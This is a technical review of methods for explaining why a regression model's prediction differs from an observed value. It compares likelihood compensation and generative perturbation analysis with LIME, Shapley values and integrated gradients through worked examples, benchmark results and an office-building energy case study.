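| 10 | (3, 1) | (0.9, 0.3) | 10 |
| 7 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 7 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (−0.9, −0.3) | 4 |

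As a user would hope, these scores are zero when the prediction is right and change sign when the deviation does. For y = 10, the corrected inputs are (2.9, 1.3), the nearest baseline at which the model predicts the observed value.

But each correction is LIME's slopes multiplied by a single number (0.3, 0 or −0.3). The observed value changes only the sign and size of the scores, as it does with the local slope of the squared error, and temperature's score is always three times humidity's.

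The l1 penalty changes this only slightly. With σ² = 1 and the penalties that Idé and colleagues used for their office building, λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the correction is (0.89, 0.16) at y = 10 and (0.31, 0) at y = 8. Humidity's correction falls to zero when the gap is small, but it can never exceed temperature's, because in a linear model the input with the steeper slope always has the larger correction.

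When the model is curved, the reading can change which input ranks first, because it determines which part of the curve the search crosses. For example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² predicts 5 at the same case, (2, 1), where both slopes are 2. With a vanishing l2 penalty, a reading of 8 gives corrections of (0.43, 0.77), and a reading of 2 gives (−1.11, −0.53). Humidity (x₂) ranks first when the building uses more than predicted, because its slope gets steeper as it rises. Temperature (x₁) ranks first when the building uses less. LIME gives (2, 2) for both readings if its samples lie close to the case.

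### One equation and several unknowns

At y = 10, a correction restores the fit exactly if 3d₁ + d₂ = 3. Each such correction leads to one of the baselines that the model maps to the observed value, so there are again infinitely many. Three of them are:

| Correction | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 3 |

A weak l2 penalty selects the first, and a weak l1 penalty selects the second. The model and the reading give no reason to prefer any of the three, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. With 12 inputs, 11 directions would remain free.

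The penalties therefore determine how the correction is divided among the inputs. Those used here treat a correction of one standard deviation as equally plausible for every input. If a building manager knows that a technician calibrated the thermometer yesterday and that the humidity sensor is ten years old, it would be reasonable to penalise the squared correction to temperature nine times as heavily. The corrections then become (0.5, 1.5), which puts humidity first.

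The choice remains even when the penalties are turned off. In a linear model with slopes (3, 1), a search that starts from zero takes every step in the direction (3, 1), so it ends at (0.9, 0.3), as it would with an l2 penalty.

The step size can matter too. Idé and colleagues start with a step size of κ = 0.1 and reduce it by 2% per round, so the steps sum to only about 5. With σ² = 1, no l2 penalty and ν = 0.05, the true minimum is very close to (1, 0), but the search would stop near (0.94, 0.15).

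More observations help only if they supply different equations. When the same correction applies to all 24 hours, a linear model gives 24 equations that all constrain the same sum, 3d₁ + d₂. A curved model's slopes vary with the weather, so each hour constrains a different combination of d₁ and d₂.

The difficulty is well known for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a case that would have produced a different result. Several valid explanations may exist, and it is unclear which of them, or how many, to show the user. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) calls this the "Rashomon effect". LC shows the user only one explanation.

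### Generative perturbation analysis

A single correction gives no idea of how uncertain it is. In their conference paper, Idé and Abe therefore treat d as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Generative perturbation analysis (GPA) starts from three assumptions:

- The observed value follows a Gaussian distribution around f(x + d), with precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance.
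- Before anyone reads the meter, each correction follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/η.
- The precision τ is unknown too, and follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b.

The third assumption allows some measurements to be noisier than others. Averaging the Gaussian distribution over all values of τ gives a t-distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and scale √(b/a). A t-distribution looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails, so very large errors are less improbable. The most probable correction then minimises

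(η/2) Σᵢ dᵢ² + ην Σᵢ |dᵢ| + (a + ½) ln(1 + (y − f(x + d))² / (2b))

Idé and Abe add the l1 term so that unimportant inputs get a score of exactly zero, and they use the same kind of search as for LC. The main change is the logarithm around the squared error. For moderate gaps it makes little difference, but for extreme ones it can make a great deal. The next table compares the two methods in the running example, with a, b and η all equal to 1 for GPA, λ and σ² equal to 1 for LC, and no l1 penalty:

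| Observed value | Observed minus predicted | LC | GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | (0.82, 0.27) | (0.84, 0.28) |
| 17 | 10 | (2.73, 0.91) | (2.76, 0.92) |
| 19 | 12 | (3.27, 1.09) | (1.02, 0.34) |

Between the last two rows, the gap grows but GPA's correction shrinks. Under a t-distribution, a gap of 12 is more probable as a large random error than as the result of very unusual inputs, so GPA attributes most of it to noise. A user may want this when a meter fails, but it also means that a smaller score doesn't imply a smaller anomaly. The reversal depends on the settings. With η = 0.1, which Idé and Abe suggest as a starting point, it occurs only when the gap is well above 30.

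#### A curve for each input

A joint distribution over 12 corrections is hard to read, so Idé and Abe want a separate curve for each input. They start from variational Bayes, which approximates a joint distribution by a product of one-dimensional ones, but the integrals it requires would be too slow for interactive use. Instead, to get the curve for temperature, they vary d₁, hold every other correction at its most probable value, and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. A grid of about 100 points is enough.

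An input that hardly affects the prediction gets a broad, flat curve around zero, because changing it barely changes how likely the reading is. Influential inputs get narrow curves, so Idé and Abe use the width to judge how informative each input is.

But the curves leave out the uncertainty about how to divide the correction between inputs. For simplicity, suppose the error variance is known to be 1, η = 0.1 and there is no l1 penalty. The most probable correction for y = 10 is then (0.89, 0.30). The shortcut gives standard deviations of 0.33 for temperature and 0.95 for humidity, while the joint distribution gives 1.04 and 3.00, about three times as large.

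The reason is the equation 3d₁ + d₂ = 3. If humidity stays at 0.30, temperature has to be close to 0.9. If humidity can also change, temperature can take many values, because humidity makes up the difference. Each curve holds the other input fixed, so it doesn't show this range of possible values. As η approaches zero, the true uncertainty grows without limit while the curves barely change. The product approximation has the same defect in this example even without the shortcut, so calculating the integrals more carefully would not help.

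#### Comparison with BayLIME

Idé and Abe compare their curves with those of *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a Bayesian version of LIME. BayLIME has a different purpose, which is to make LIME's slopes vary less from one random sample to the next. It does this by combining the slopes with prior knowledge, for instance from explanations of similar cases.

BayLIME also returns a variance for each slope. For numerical inputs and equally weighted points, it is approximately

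1 / (prior precision + noise precision × weight × number of points)

This formula has no term specific to any one input, so temperature and humidity get curves of the same width. Idé and Abe prove this for independent sample points with variance 1 and conclude that BayLIME's uncertainty does not depend on the model.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. In two of its three modes, BayLIME estimates the noise precision from the sampled predictions, so the curves would be wider for a model that a straight line fits poorly, though still equally wide for all inputs. In practice the widths would also differ by chance, because Idé and Abe used 10 sample points, and the sum of 10 squared random draws has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5.

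BayLIME and GPA measure different kinds of uncertainty. BayLIME's variance measures uncertainty in the slope due to the finite number of queries, so it shrinks as that number grows. GPA's curves represent uncertainty about which correction belongs to the reading, so more queries would not narrow them.

### Two objections and the replies

In the companion paper, Idé and Abe respond to the objection that real data are rarely Gaussian by repeating that only the errors have to be Gaussian. They cite the precedent of Gauss, who used his distribution to describe errors in astronomy rather than the motion of the planets.

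For a single case with weak penalties, the shape of the error distribution hardly matters, because any distribution that peaks at zero leads to a correction d that makes f(x + d) equal to y. The shape becomes important when LC must split the gap between the correction and noise, or when one correction must cover a whole day of data.

The comparison with astronomy is weaker when the model lacks a relevant input, because in the astronomy case the model is adequate and the errors come from measurement. A model without a holiday calendar has small errors on most days and large errors of one sign on a few, so its errors don't follow a single bell curve. GPA's t-distribution fits occasional large errors better, but it is also symmetric around zero.

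The other objection is that LC trusts the meter. Idé and Abe's reply, that ordinary measurement error does no harm because y is a random variable, is true only to a limited extent. In the linear example, LC leaves a fraction

λσ² / (λσ² + 10)

of the gap uncorrected. With λ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, that is just under 5%. With σ² = 20 it is half. The fraction is the same for a reading of 10 and a reading of 1,000, so LC doesn't become more suspicious of the meter as the reading becomes more absurd.

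Their concession about errors far outside the expected range applies to many of the alarms that would lead someone to run LC. When such an alarm goes off, the reading is already improbable for its inputs, and a broken meter is one common reason. A failed meter that happens to show 10 produces the same (0.9, 0.3) as a real surge in demand.

The concession is also too broad as a statement about other methods. A program can give the reading its own score if it treats the reading as one more measurement that may need correcting, as Sipple's comparison with the nearest normal case does. The score doesn't prove that the meter is faulty, but it does make the meter one of the things to check.

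### Repairing an anomaly with knowledge of normal data

Anomaly detection research has produced similar methods for data without a separate observed value. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) minimises an objective much like LC's, with one term that pushes the case towards a normal result and another that keeps it close to the original. It first selects the features to use in the explanation, which reduces the number of possible answers.

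*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) repairs anomalies in images and in sensor data from industrial systems. It trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise, on normal examples only. The model then regenerates the anomalous region of the input and leaves the rest largely unchanged.

Ji and colleagues also give four conditions for a good repair. It should lower both the overall anomaly score and the score of the anomalous region, keep the normal region similar to the original, and not make the normal region's score much worse. They turn these conditions into penalties that guide the generation but don't guarantee that the result will meet every condition.

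This approach replaces LC's preference for small corrections with a learned model of normal data, so its corrections should be realistic. It requires a large set of normal examples, which a user in the doubly black-box setting does not have.

Even a good description of normal data may allow more than one repair. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya et al., 2024) illustrates this with coloured handwritten digits. Normal images show either a red digit or a one in any colour, and the anomaly is a green seven. Removing the horizontal bar turns it into a green one, and changing the colour turns it into a red seven. Both are normal, so there is no answer to whether the shape or the colour was at fault. Liznerski and colleagues train their generator to produce several distinct repairs and show the user all of them. The same could be done for the building by listing "1 standard deviation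 hotter" next to "3 standard deviations more humid".

### Later methods for regression and sensor data

*A Bayesian explanation of machine learning models* (Long, 2024) builds on LC but takes its prior for the inputs from data. Long aims to explain why an observed value is unusual relative to the most common value or the mean, rather than the model's prediction. In the paper's synthetic example, y is exactly the sum of three inputs, so a correct model has no prediction error to explain.

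The example tests whether a realistic prior determines how blame is divided among the inputs. Each input has peaks near 0, 4 and 8. The outlier is −6.2 and the most common value is 15.7. Long finds the most probable inputs for 15.7, about 8, 8 and 0, and compares the outlier's inputs with them. This gives the three inputs scores of 48%, 45% and 7%.

But inputs of about 8, 0 and 8 also add up to nearly 15.7, and under his distributions they are about three quarters as probable. Using them as the reference point would lower the second input's share to about 8% and raise the third's to about 46%. A prior from data gives a reason to choose one answer, but here the reason is weak and the choice has a large effect on the scores.

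*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces one sensor's readings with normal values that fit the other sensors, and measures the average change in the output. For the squared deviation in the running example, with y = 10 and noise variance 1, this gives 7.3 for temperature, 4.5 for humidity and 8 for the meter reading. The meter reading scores highest because replacing it alone with a typical value removes most of the error. Like AR-Pro, the method needs data on normal behaviour. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (2024) takes a causal approach to prediction errors instead.

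Idé has since co-written a paper on a method that doesn't use the observed value in its scores. In *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) look for the manufacturing steps that cause defects in semiconductor wafers. They criticise Shapley values, integrated gradients and local linear models as deviation-agnostic, but they mean that these methods ignore how far an input departs from a normal state of the process.

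Their own score for a step is the predicted defect density after that step minus the prediction before it. The scores add up to the final prediction minus the prediction for an empty history, so the method is also deviation-agnostic under the 2023 definition. Engineers use the measured defect density to choose which wafer to examine, but a different measurement for the same wafer would leave every score unchanged.

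## What the experiments found

The theorems hold without experiments, but experiments can show how much scores that ignore the observed value mislead users in practice, and whether likelihood compensation (LC) and generative perturbation analysis (GPA) do better. Most of the evidence comes from the three IBM papers that introduced these two methods and compared them with the older methods applied to the deviation, f(x) − y.

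### Two test functions

In their conference paper, Idé and Abe use a function for which they can work out the scores by hand:

f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂)

At x = (½, 0) the prediction is 0. With observed values of 1, 0 and −1, the scores for (x₁, x₂) are:

| Observed value | LIME | Shapley values | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
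| 1 | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−⅔, 8/3) | (−1/6, 0) |
| 0 | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−⅔, 8/3) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−⅔, 8/3) | (1/6, 0) |

Only GPA's scores change, and LC gives the same ones here. They are horizontal distances to the curve: with x₂ at 0, the prediction reaches 1 at x₁ = ⅓ and −1 at x₁ = ⅔. The choice of baseline decides whether integrated gradients gives the larger score to x₁ or to x₂. The Shapley values assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a range such as −4 to 4. Knowing one input then leaves the average prediction at 0, so the two inputs always share f(x) equally, and at this point there is nothing to share. (The companion paper prints a sine in place of the second cosine. This must be a misprint, because the prediction would then be 0 for every x₁ whenever x₂ is 0.)

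Idé and Abe argue that an ideal method would give a score to x₁ alone when y is 1 or −1, and no score when y is 0. GPA does this, but the standard is close to GPA's definition. Idé and Abe describe the two outliers as shifts in x₁, although an error in y would produce the same two points.

LIME also assigns a score only to x₁. It does so even when there is no gap, and the score has the same sign on both sides of the curve. A user who knows the deviation, y − f(x), can correct both problems by dividing it by LIME's slope of −2π. This gives −0.159, 0 and 0.159, close to GPA's −0.167, 0 and 0.167.

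In 2021, Idé and colleagues ran a similar test with the "Mexican hat", a function with a central peak and a shallow trough around it. It is proportional to

(1 − ½(x₁² + x₂²)) · exp(−½(x₁² + x₂²))

At (1, 0) the slope for x₁ is −0.29, which implies a prediction of about 0.10. The experiment compared the scores for observed values of 0.2 and 0, one above the prediction and one below it. LIME gave −0.29 both times. The Shapley values and the Z-scores, which count how many standard deviations each input lies from its mean, did not change either. With a negligible penalty, LC's correction to x₁ is about −0.34 for the higher value and 0.41 for the lower one. Dividing the gap by LIME's slope gives −0.36 and 0.33, which match LC's corrections less closely than before because the function bends more over these distances.

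In both tests, the function is flat in the x₂ direction, so only x₁ can receive a slope or a correction. The tests show that LC and GPA respond to the observed value, but they can't show whether either method divides a correction sensibly between two inputs that both affect the function.

### House prices and diabetes

For more realistic tests, Idé and Abe trained models on three public datasets:

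| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Cases | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | median home price in a district | 506 | 13 | random forest |
| California Housing | median house value in a small area | 20,640 | 8 or 9, depending on the paper | gradient-boosted trees |
| Diabetes | progression of the disease | 442 | 10 | neural network |

In each experiment, the researchers held out 20% of the cases, computed anomaly scores for them and explained the highest scores. The diabetes network has an R² of 0.54 on test data in the companion paper, so it leaves almost half of the variation in disease progression unexplained. A large prediction error therefore does not necessarily mean that the patient is unusual.

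For the top diabetes outlier, every method in the conference paper ranks body-mass index (BMI) and the blood measurement s5 highest. GPA gives BMI a score of −0.81 and s5 a score of −0.55. The patient's disease had progressed much less than the network predicted, and lower values of both inputs would bring the prediction down towards the observation. LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give BMI a positive score. LIME does so because the prediction rises with BMI at this point, and the other two do so because the prediction for this patient is above average.

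The opposite signs are consistent, because small corrections have the same signs as LIME's slopes when the model predicted too little and the reverse when it predicted too much. A user who has the slopes and knows the direction of the error can work out that a lower BMI would fit the observation better.

Idé and Abe value the signs of GPA's scores for suggesting how to improve things, and they say the patient would have looked normal if "a little skinnier". But the correction describes a patient for whom this outcome would be typical. This patient's disease had already progressed less than expected, and the score is not a medical reason to lose weight.

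The housing results are easier to accept as descriptions. For the top Boston outlier, LC gives the number of rooms a negative score, which means the homes have too many rooms for such a low price. Lowering the number by about half a standard deviation would put the district in the densest part of the data. Idé and Abe suggest that a buyer might see a bargain, while a modeller might suspect that the forest has not properly learned how rooms affect price.

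In the California data, LC gives the top outlier a large positive score for median income, which was low for the value of the houses. The Z-score also clearly flags household size, which was unusual, but the other methods give it almost no weight because it hardly affects the prediction. An input can be far from its average without contributing to a prediction error. GPA also gave a single correction for the three most unusual California areas together. Its clearest result was a lower latitude, since such high prices would be less surprising further south.

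#### Shapley values under resampling

Shapley values depend on a sample of typical cases, so a different sample gives different scores. In the 2021 paper, the three largest Shapley scores for the Boston outliers varied by 35.3% of their mean when Idé and colleagues resampled the data. Computing the scores from all 53,248 combinations also took about an hour per case on a laptop, compared with a few seconds for LC. The later papers sample the combinations instead, which removes most of the difference in time.

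In the companion paper, Idé and Abe studied this variation more closely for the second Boston outlier. They drew ten samples of 100 cases from the training data and computed the Shapley values from each. For the number of rooms, the spread between samples was larger than the score. They concluded that this score is not at all trustworthy, and reported that samples of 200 cases gave similar results.

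The score looks unstable partly because it is close to zero, and any score near zero will look unstable relative to its size. This district has a nearly average number of rooms, so some of the sampled districts have more and others fewer, and their contributions cancel. Doubling the sample should reduce the spread by only about 30%, so the result for 200 cases is not surprising.

LIME, integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and LC show no such variation because they don't use the sample. This is an advantage for a user who has only a hundred cases, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate, since a fixed baseline is itself a choice that resampling doesn't test. The experiment also supports the theorem that links Shapley values to baseline-averaged integrated gradients, because the two methods gave similar scores and were unstable for the same inputs.

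### How closely the methods agree

Single outliers don't show how often the methods differ, so Idé and Abe took the five highest-scoring outliers in each dataset and measured how well each of the other methods agreed with a reference method of their own, LC in the companion paper and GPA in the conference paper. The following table gives two of their measures. The first is the share of inputs in the reference method's top quarter that are also in the other method's top quarter. The second is the share of inputs to which the two methods don't give conflicting signs.

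| Dataset | Method | Top inputs, against LC | Top inputs, against GPA | Signs, against LC | Signs, against GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | LIME | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| | Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| | Z-score | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| California | LIME | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
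| | Shapley values | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Z-score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Diabetes | LIME | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| | Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| | Z-score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A quarter of the inputs is two in California and Diabetes, and three in Boston. Picking them at random would give an average of 0.20 to 0.25, roughly the same as the Z-score. The three deviation-agnostic methods usually do far better. In California, LIME's top two inputs match LC's for all five outliers.

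The signs look much worse, but this measure is hard to interpret because it counts a zero as agreeing with any sign, and LC and GPA give many zeros. If LC gives non-zero scores to three of ten inputs and another method gets all three signs wrong, that method still scores 0.70. The Z-score uses neither the model nor the observed value, yet it scores between 0.60 and 0.74. Integrated gradients and Shapley values seldom score much higher, and sometimes score lower.

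The strangest result is for LIME's signs in California, which scored 0.48 against LC but 0.95 against GPA. The conference paper reports that LC and GPA agree on 97% of the signs there, so the difference must come from the outliers, the trained models or the settings. The direction of the outliers may explain it. LIME's signs would mostly match LC's if the observed values were all above the predictions, and mostly conflict if they were all below. Neither paper lists the direction of all five deviations, so readers can't check this.

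The settings had some influence. In the companion paper, Idé and Abe adjusted LC's penalties so that its scores were about as concentrated as those of integrated gradients. In the conference paper, they changed GPA's settings when its curves looked inconsistent with its most probable correction. They also report rank correlations, which compare how two methods rank all the inputs by the size of their scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.87 between LIME and LC in California and 0.49 in Boston. Between LIME and GPA, it is 0.67 in California and 0.25 in Boston.

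Idé and Abe report that the methods disagree in roughly 20 to 30% of cases, and attribute this to the fact that LC and GPA use the observed value while the others don't. The tables can't establish that cause, because the methods also differ in their penalties, in how far from the case they evaluate the model, and in whether they need a baseline. Testing the explanation would require changing the observed value, y, for the same outliers and measuring the agreement again.

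#### What the older methods lose

On this evidence, a user who only wants to know which two or three inputs to check first loses little by using an older method. The anomaly score has already selected cases with a large gap, so it matters less that LIME would give the same scores to a case with no gap. The user can recover most of the signs from LIME by checking whether the prediction was too high or too low. The loss is greater for sharply curved models, where LC may rank the inputs differently.

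These results don't show that any of the methods is right, because agreement with LC measures accuracy only if LC is accurate, and nobody knows which inputs, if any, caused the outliers in these datasets. Takeishi and Kawahara avoided this problem by altering one measurement in normal cases and checking whether each method ranked that measurement first, but the three IBM papers contain no such test.

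LC could fail to rank a faulty reading first. In the running example, f = 3x₁ + x₂, suppose the true temperature is 2 and the true humidity is 1. The meter correctly reads 7, but a faulty sensor reports a humidity of 4, so the model predicts 10. With a vanishing l2 penalty, LC's corrections are −0.9 for temperature and −0.3 for humidity, which ranks the faulty humidity reading second. LIME also ranks it second, with slopes of 3 and 1.

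### The office building

The only trial under working conditions took place at an office building in India. A commercial tool forecast the total power consumption from 12 inputs, including temperature, humidity, time of day and day of the week. The researchers could not see how the tool worked. Idé and colleagues first asked 10 professionals what kind of explanation would help them most. The professionals wanted to know how uncertain the forecasts were and to have past anomalies diagnosed.

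The data covered one month at hourly intervals. The anomaly score was noticeably high on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Because the researchers could not compute Shapley values or integrated gradients here, they compared LC only with LIME and the Z-score. They computed one LC correction for each day and plotted the size of the scores.

LC's scores rose for a few inputs on the anomalous days. Around Thursday 19 October, these were the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that people were using the building as they would at a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October, and many employees were away on the days around the 19th. Idé and colleagues concluded that the equipment was probably not at fault and that the model lacked a complete calendar.

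LIME's scores showed little beyond a regular weekly pattern, and strengthening the penalty up to 1 barely changed them. The Z-scores followed the weather.

LC gave the building's managers a useful hint by suggesting that the cause was the calendar rather than the air conditioning. But the comparison with LIME was an easy test for LC, because the theorem already implies that an unexpected meter reading can't make LIME's scores jump. A stronger baseline would have been LIME's slopes multiplied by each day's average deviation. Those scores would also have risen on the holidays, and they would probably have included the weekend indicators if the forecast depended strongly on them. The anomaly score had already identified the dates, and someone who knew the Indian holidays might have needed nothing more.

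The feedback is hard to weigh. Idé and colleagues write that the professionals "highly appreciated" the insights, but they don't say how many gave an opinion or whether any saw the other methods' results. The researchers reasonably preferred experts to a larger survey of lay users, because outsiders find such systems hard to understand. They also chose penalties that gave the scale and number of non-zero scores the experts liked. According to the companion paper, IBM has since built LC into a software product.

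### Large errors in retail forecasts

Another group, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), noticed the practical problem before the first of the IBM papers appeared. For *Why Does My Model Fail?*, they worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer that was considering more complex models for its sales forecasts. Its analysts found such models hard to accept, especially when a forecast was far from the actual sales. In preliminary experiments, the inputs LIME ranked highest were similar for forecasts with large errors and for reasonable ones.

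This is independent evidence that LIME doesn't help with errors, but it differs from the theorem, which concerns one case with different observed values. Lucic and colleagues compared different cases, whose LIME scores could have differed. They also objected that LIME's linear approximation has its own error, which can be considerable when the sales figures run into the millions.

Their alternative, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), tells the user which input values would have led to an acceptable forecast:

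1. Call an error large if it exceeds the third quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles.
2. Use LIME to choose the most important inputs for the forecast in question.
3. Change these inputs one at a time, drawing new values from the usual range among cases with reasonable forecasts.
4. Run the model on each altered case, and keep those whose forecast is close enough to the actual sales that the error is no longer large.
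5. From the cases that remain, report a range for each input (the mean plus or minus one standard deviation) and whether the forecast rises or falls with it.

Step 4 uses the observed value, so the ranges can change with it. The choice of inputs in step 2 does not use it. One of their examples concerns the monthly sales of a single store:

| Input | Actual value | Range for a reasonable forecast |
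|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Headcount | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

The forecast rises with all five inputs, so the table suggests that the model predicted too much for an unusually large store. The five rows probably all reflect the store's size, since bigger stores tend to have more of everything. Lucic and colleagues assume that large errors come from input values that were rare in the training data. That assumption fits this store, but it would not fit the Indian office on 19 October, when the recorded inputs were those of an ordinary Thursday.

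In a study with 75 participants, people who saw these explanations answered objective questions about the model's predictions with 81.1% accuracy. They also understood significantly better than a control group why the model made large errors, and this held for both practitioners and researchers. The IBM papers have no user study of comparable size. However, the study's questions tested whether people could follow the model, for instance by predicting its output or changing an input to alter it, which someone can do well without knowing why sales at a particular store were low.

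Nobody seems to have compared MC-BRP with LC directly. Idé and colleagues cite MC-BRP but use LIME as a stand-in for it in their experiments. LIME is a poor substitute here because it lacks the step in MC-BRP that takes the observed value into account.

### How well the methods describe the model

Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a method explains the prediction, not the gap between prediction and observation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) evaluates attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations known for chaotic behaviour. Its SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the expected prediction. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares how integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME explain the score for the predicted class on tabular data. It converts all scores to absolute values, so it could not detect a wrong sign.

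Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test how well these explanations describe f by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from them. They reason that this should be possible if an explanation captures how the model uses its inputs. For SHAP, they take an input's scores in many training cases, sort them by the input's value into 20 groups and average each group, which gives one curve per input. To predict a new case, they read a value off each curve and add these values together, plus a constant that sets the overall level. For LIME, they first multiply each slope by the input's distance from its mean to turn it into a contribution to the prediction.

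The test covered 13 real datasets and four types of model. Besides SHAP and LIME, it included partial dependence, which averages the prediction with one input held at each of its values in turn, and accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the prediction as one input rises. The table gives the R² between the rebuilt and original predictions on unseen cases. In the second column, each curve could be stretched or shrunk for a better fit.

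| Method | R², curves simply added | R², curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP thus conveys about 80% of the variation in the model's predictions. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along its curves, R² fell to −0.416, worse than always predicting the average, so the original result depended on the content of the explanation. Most of LIME's deficit is an error of scale, caused by a penalty that shrinks the slopes. SHAP's lead appears only when the inputs depend on each other. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP was slightly behind partial dependence. The study does not cover integrated gradients.

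Given these results, poor descriptions of the model are unlikely to be why SHAP and LIME fail to explain prediction errors. Better descriptions would not help, because even a perfect copy of f would make the same errors as f and contain no information about why the observations differed from the predictions.

Selbæk and Hammer also found that, in regression mode, the standard LIME software stores two copies of its slopes, one with the signs reversed. A programmer would naturally read the reversed copy, which would make any comparison of signs wrong. They caught this mistake during development and now check that LIME returns a positive slope for a model whose output is known to rise with the input. Replications of the BMI result should include the same check.

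Their last experiment tested measures used to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each measure rated the intact version higher, where guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether replacing high-scoring inputs changes the prediction as the scores imply, did so 98% of the time. Sparseness, which is higher when an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, did so 35% of the time, because random noise tends to inflate a few scores relative to the rest. Idé and Abe count the sparse scores of LC and LIME as an advantage over Shapley values. Sparse scores are easier to read, but their sparseness is no evidence that they identify the right inputs.

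## Whether any input is responsible for the gap

LC and GPA give scores that depend on the observed value, but an input with a high score did not necessarily cause the gap. Idé and colleagues still call LC's output a "responsibility score". Idé and Abe justify the word by noting that every correction would be zero if the case were perfectly normal. This is a weak test, because LIME's slope multiplied by the deviation would also be zero in that case.

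Sensitivity is how much the prediction would change if an input changed. An input is responsible for the gap only if something about it was out of order in this case and there would have been no gap otherwise. In the running example, f = 3x₁ + x₂, LC's 3-to-1 split between temperature and humidity reflects only the model's sensitivity, and it would be the same if the humidity sensor had failed. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) similarly objects that LC's corrections relate to a prediction model and are therefore "not necessarily causal".

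### What a correction can reveal about each source

Of the five sources, only a faulty input reading is a fault that a correction to the inputs can correctly describe. Even then, the user needs some idea of which input is wrong. When a sensor reported a humidity of 4 instead of 1, LC spread the correction over both inputs. A technician who already suspected that sensor could hold the temperature fixed and get a correction of exactly −3 for humidity.

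If the model is nonlinear, several hours of data can turn that suspicion into evidence. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂², where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is humidity, and suppose the humidity sensor always reads 1 too high. When the true humidity is 1, the prediction is 3 too high, and when it is 2, the prediction is 5 too high. A humidity correction of −1 removes both gaps, whereas temperature would need corrections of −1.5 and −2.5. The constant humidity correction is good evidence that the humidity sensor is at fault.

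If the meter is wrong, any correction to the inputs is spurious, and it is useful only when it is implausible enough to cast doubt on the meter. With the original model and a reading of 40, LC with a vanishing penalty returns (9.9, 3.3). The weather cannot have been ten standard deviations hotter than recorded, so the user should check the meter. A smaller meter error produces a plausible correction, which gives the user no reason to check.

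An error in the model can produce the same corrections as an error in a sensor. Suppose the building's actual consumption is 4x₁ + x₂. At (2, 1) the building uses 9 where the model predicts 7, and the correction is (0.6, 0.2). At (−2, 1) it uses −7 where the model predicts −5, and the correction is (−0.6, −0.2). Over many hours the user would notice that the corrections rise with the temperature. This could mean that the model's slope is too shallow, but a perfect model would give the same corrections if the thermometer under-reported every departure from the average by a quarter.

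A gap due to chance also produces corrections. If the readings scatter around the prediction with variance 1, an ordinary gap of 1 produces the corrections (0.3, 0.1), and nothing in that output shows that the gap is noise. Only repetition can reveal this, since corrections for random errors change sign from hour to hour without a pattern.

When the model lacks a variable, LC can only show which of the available inputs would have had a similar effect, as it did for the Indian office building.

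### The holiday

On the holiday, Thursday 19 October, every calendar input was correct, yet LC gave high scores to the time of day and the weekend indicators. Taken literally, the correction turns a Thursday into a weekend day. The corrected input may not describe a possible day, because the model has a separate indicator for each type of day, and LC can partly raise the Saturday indicator without lowering the others.

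The scores were still useful, because someone who learns that a Thursday looked like a weekend will soon think of holidays. LC also fitted one correction to all 24 hours, so the correction had to suit the hourly pattern of consumption as well as the daily total. A failed air conditioner would probably have lowered consumption most in the afternoon, so the managers had some reason to check the calendar before the equipment.

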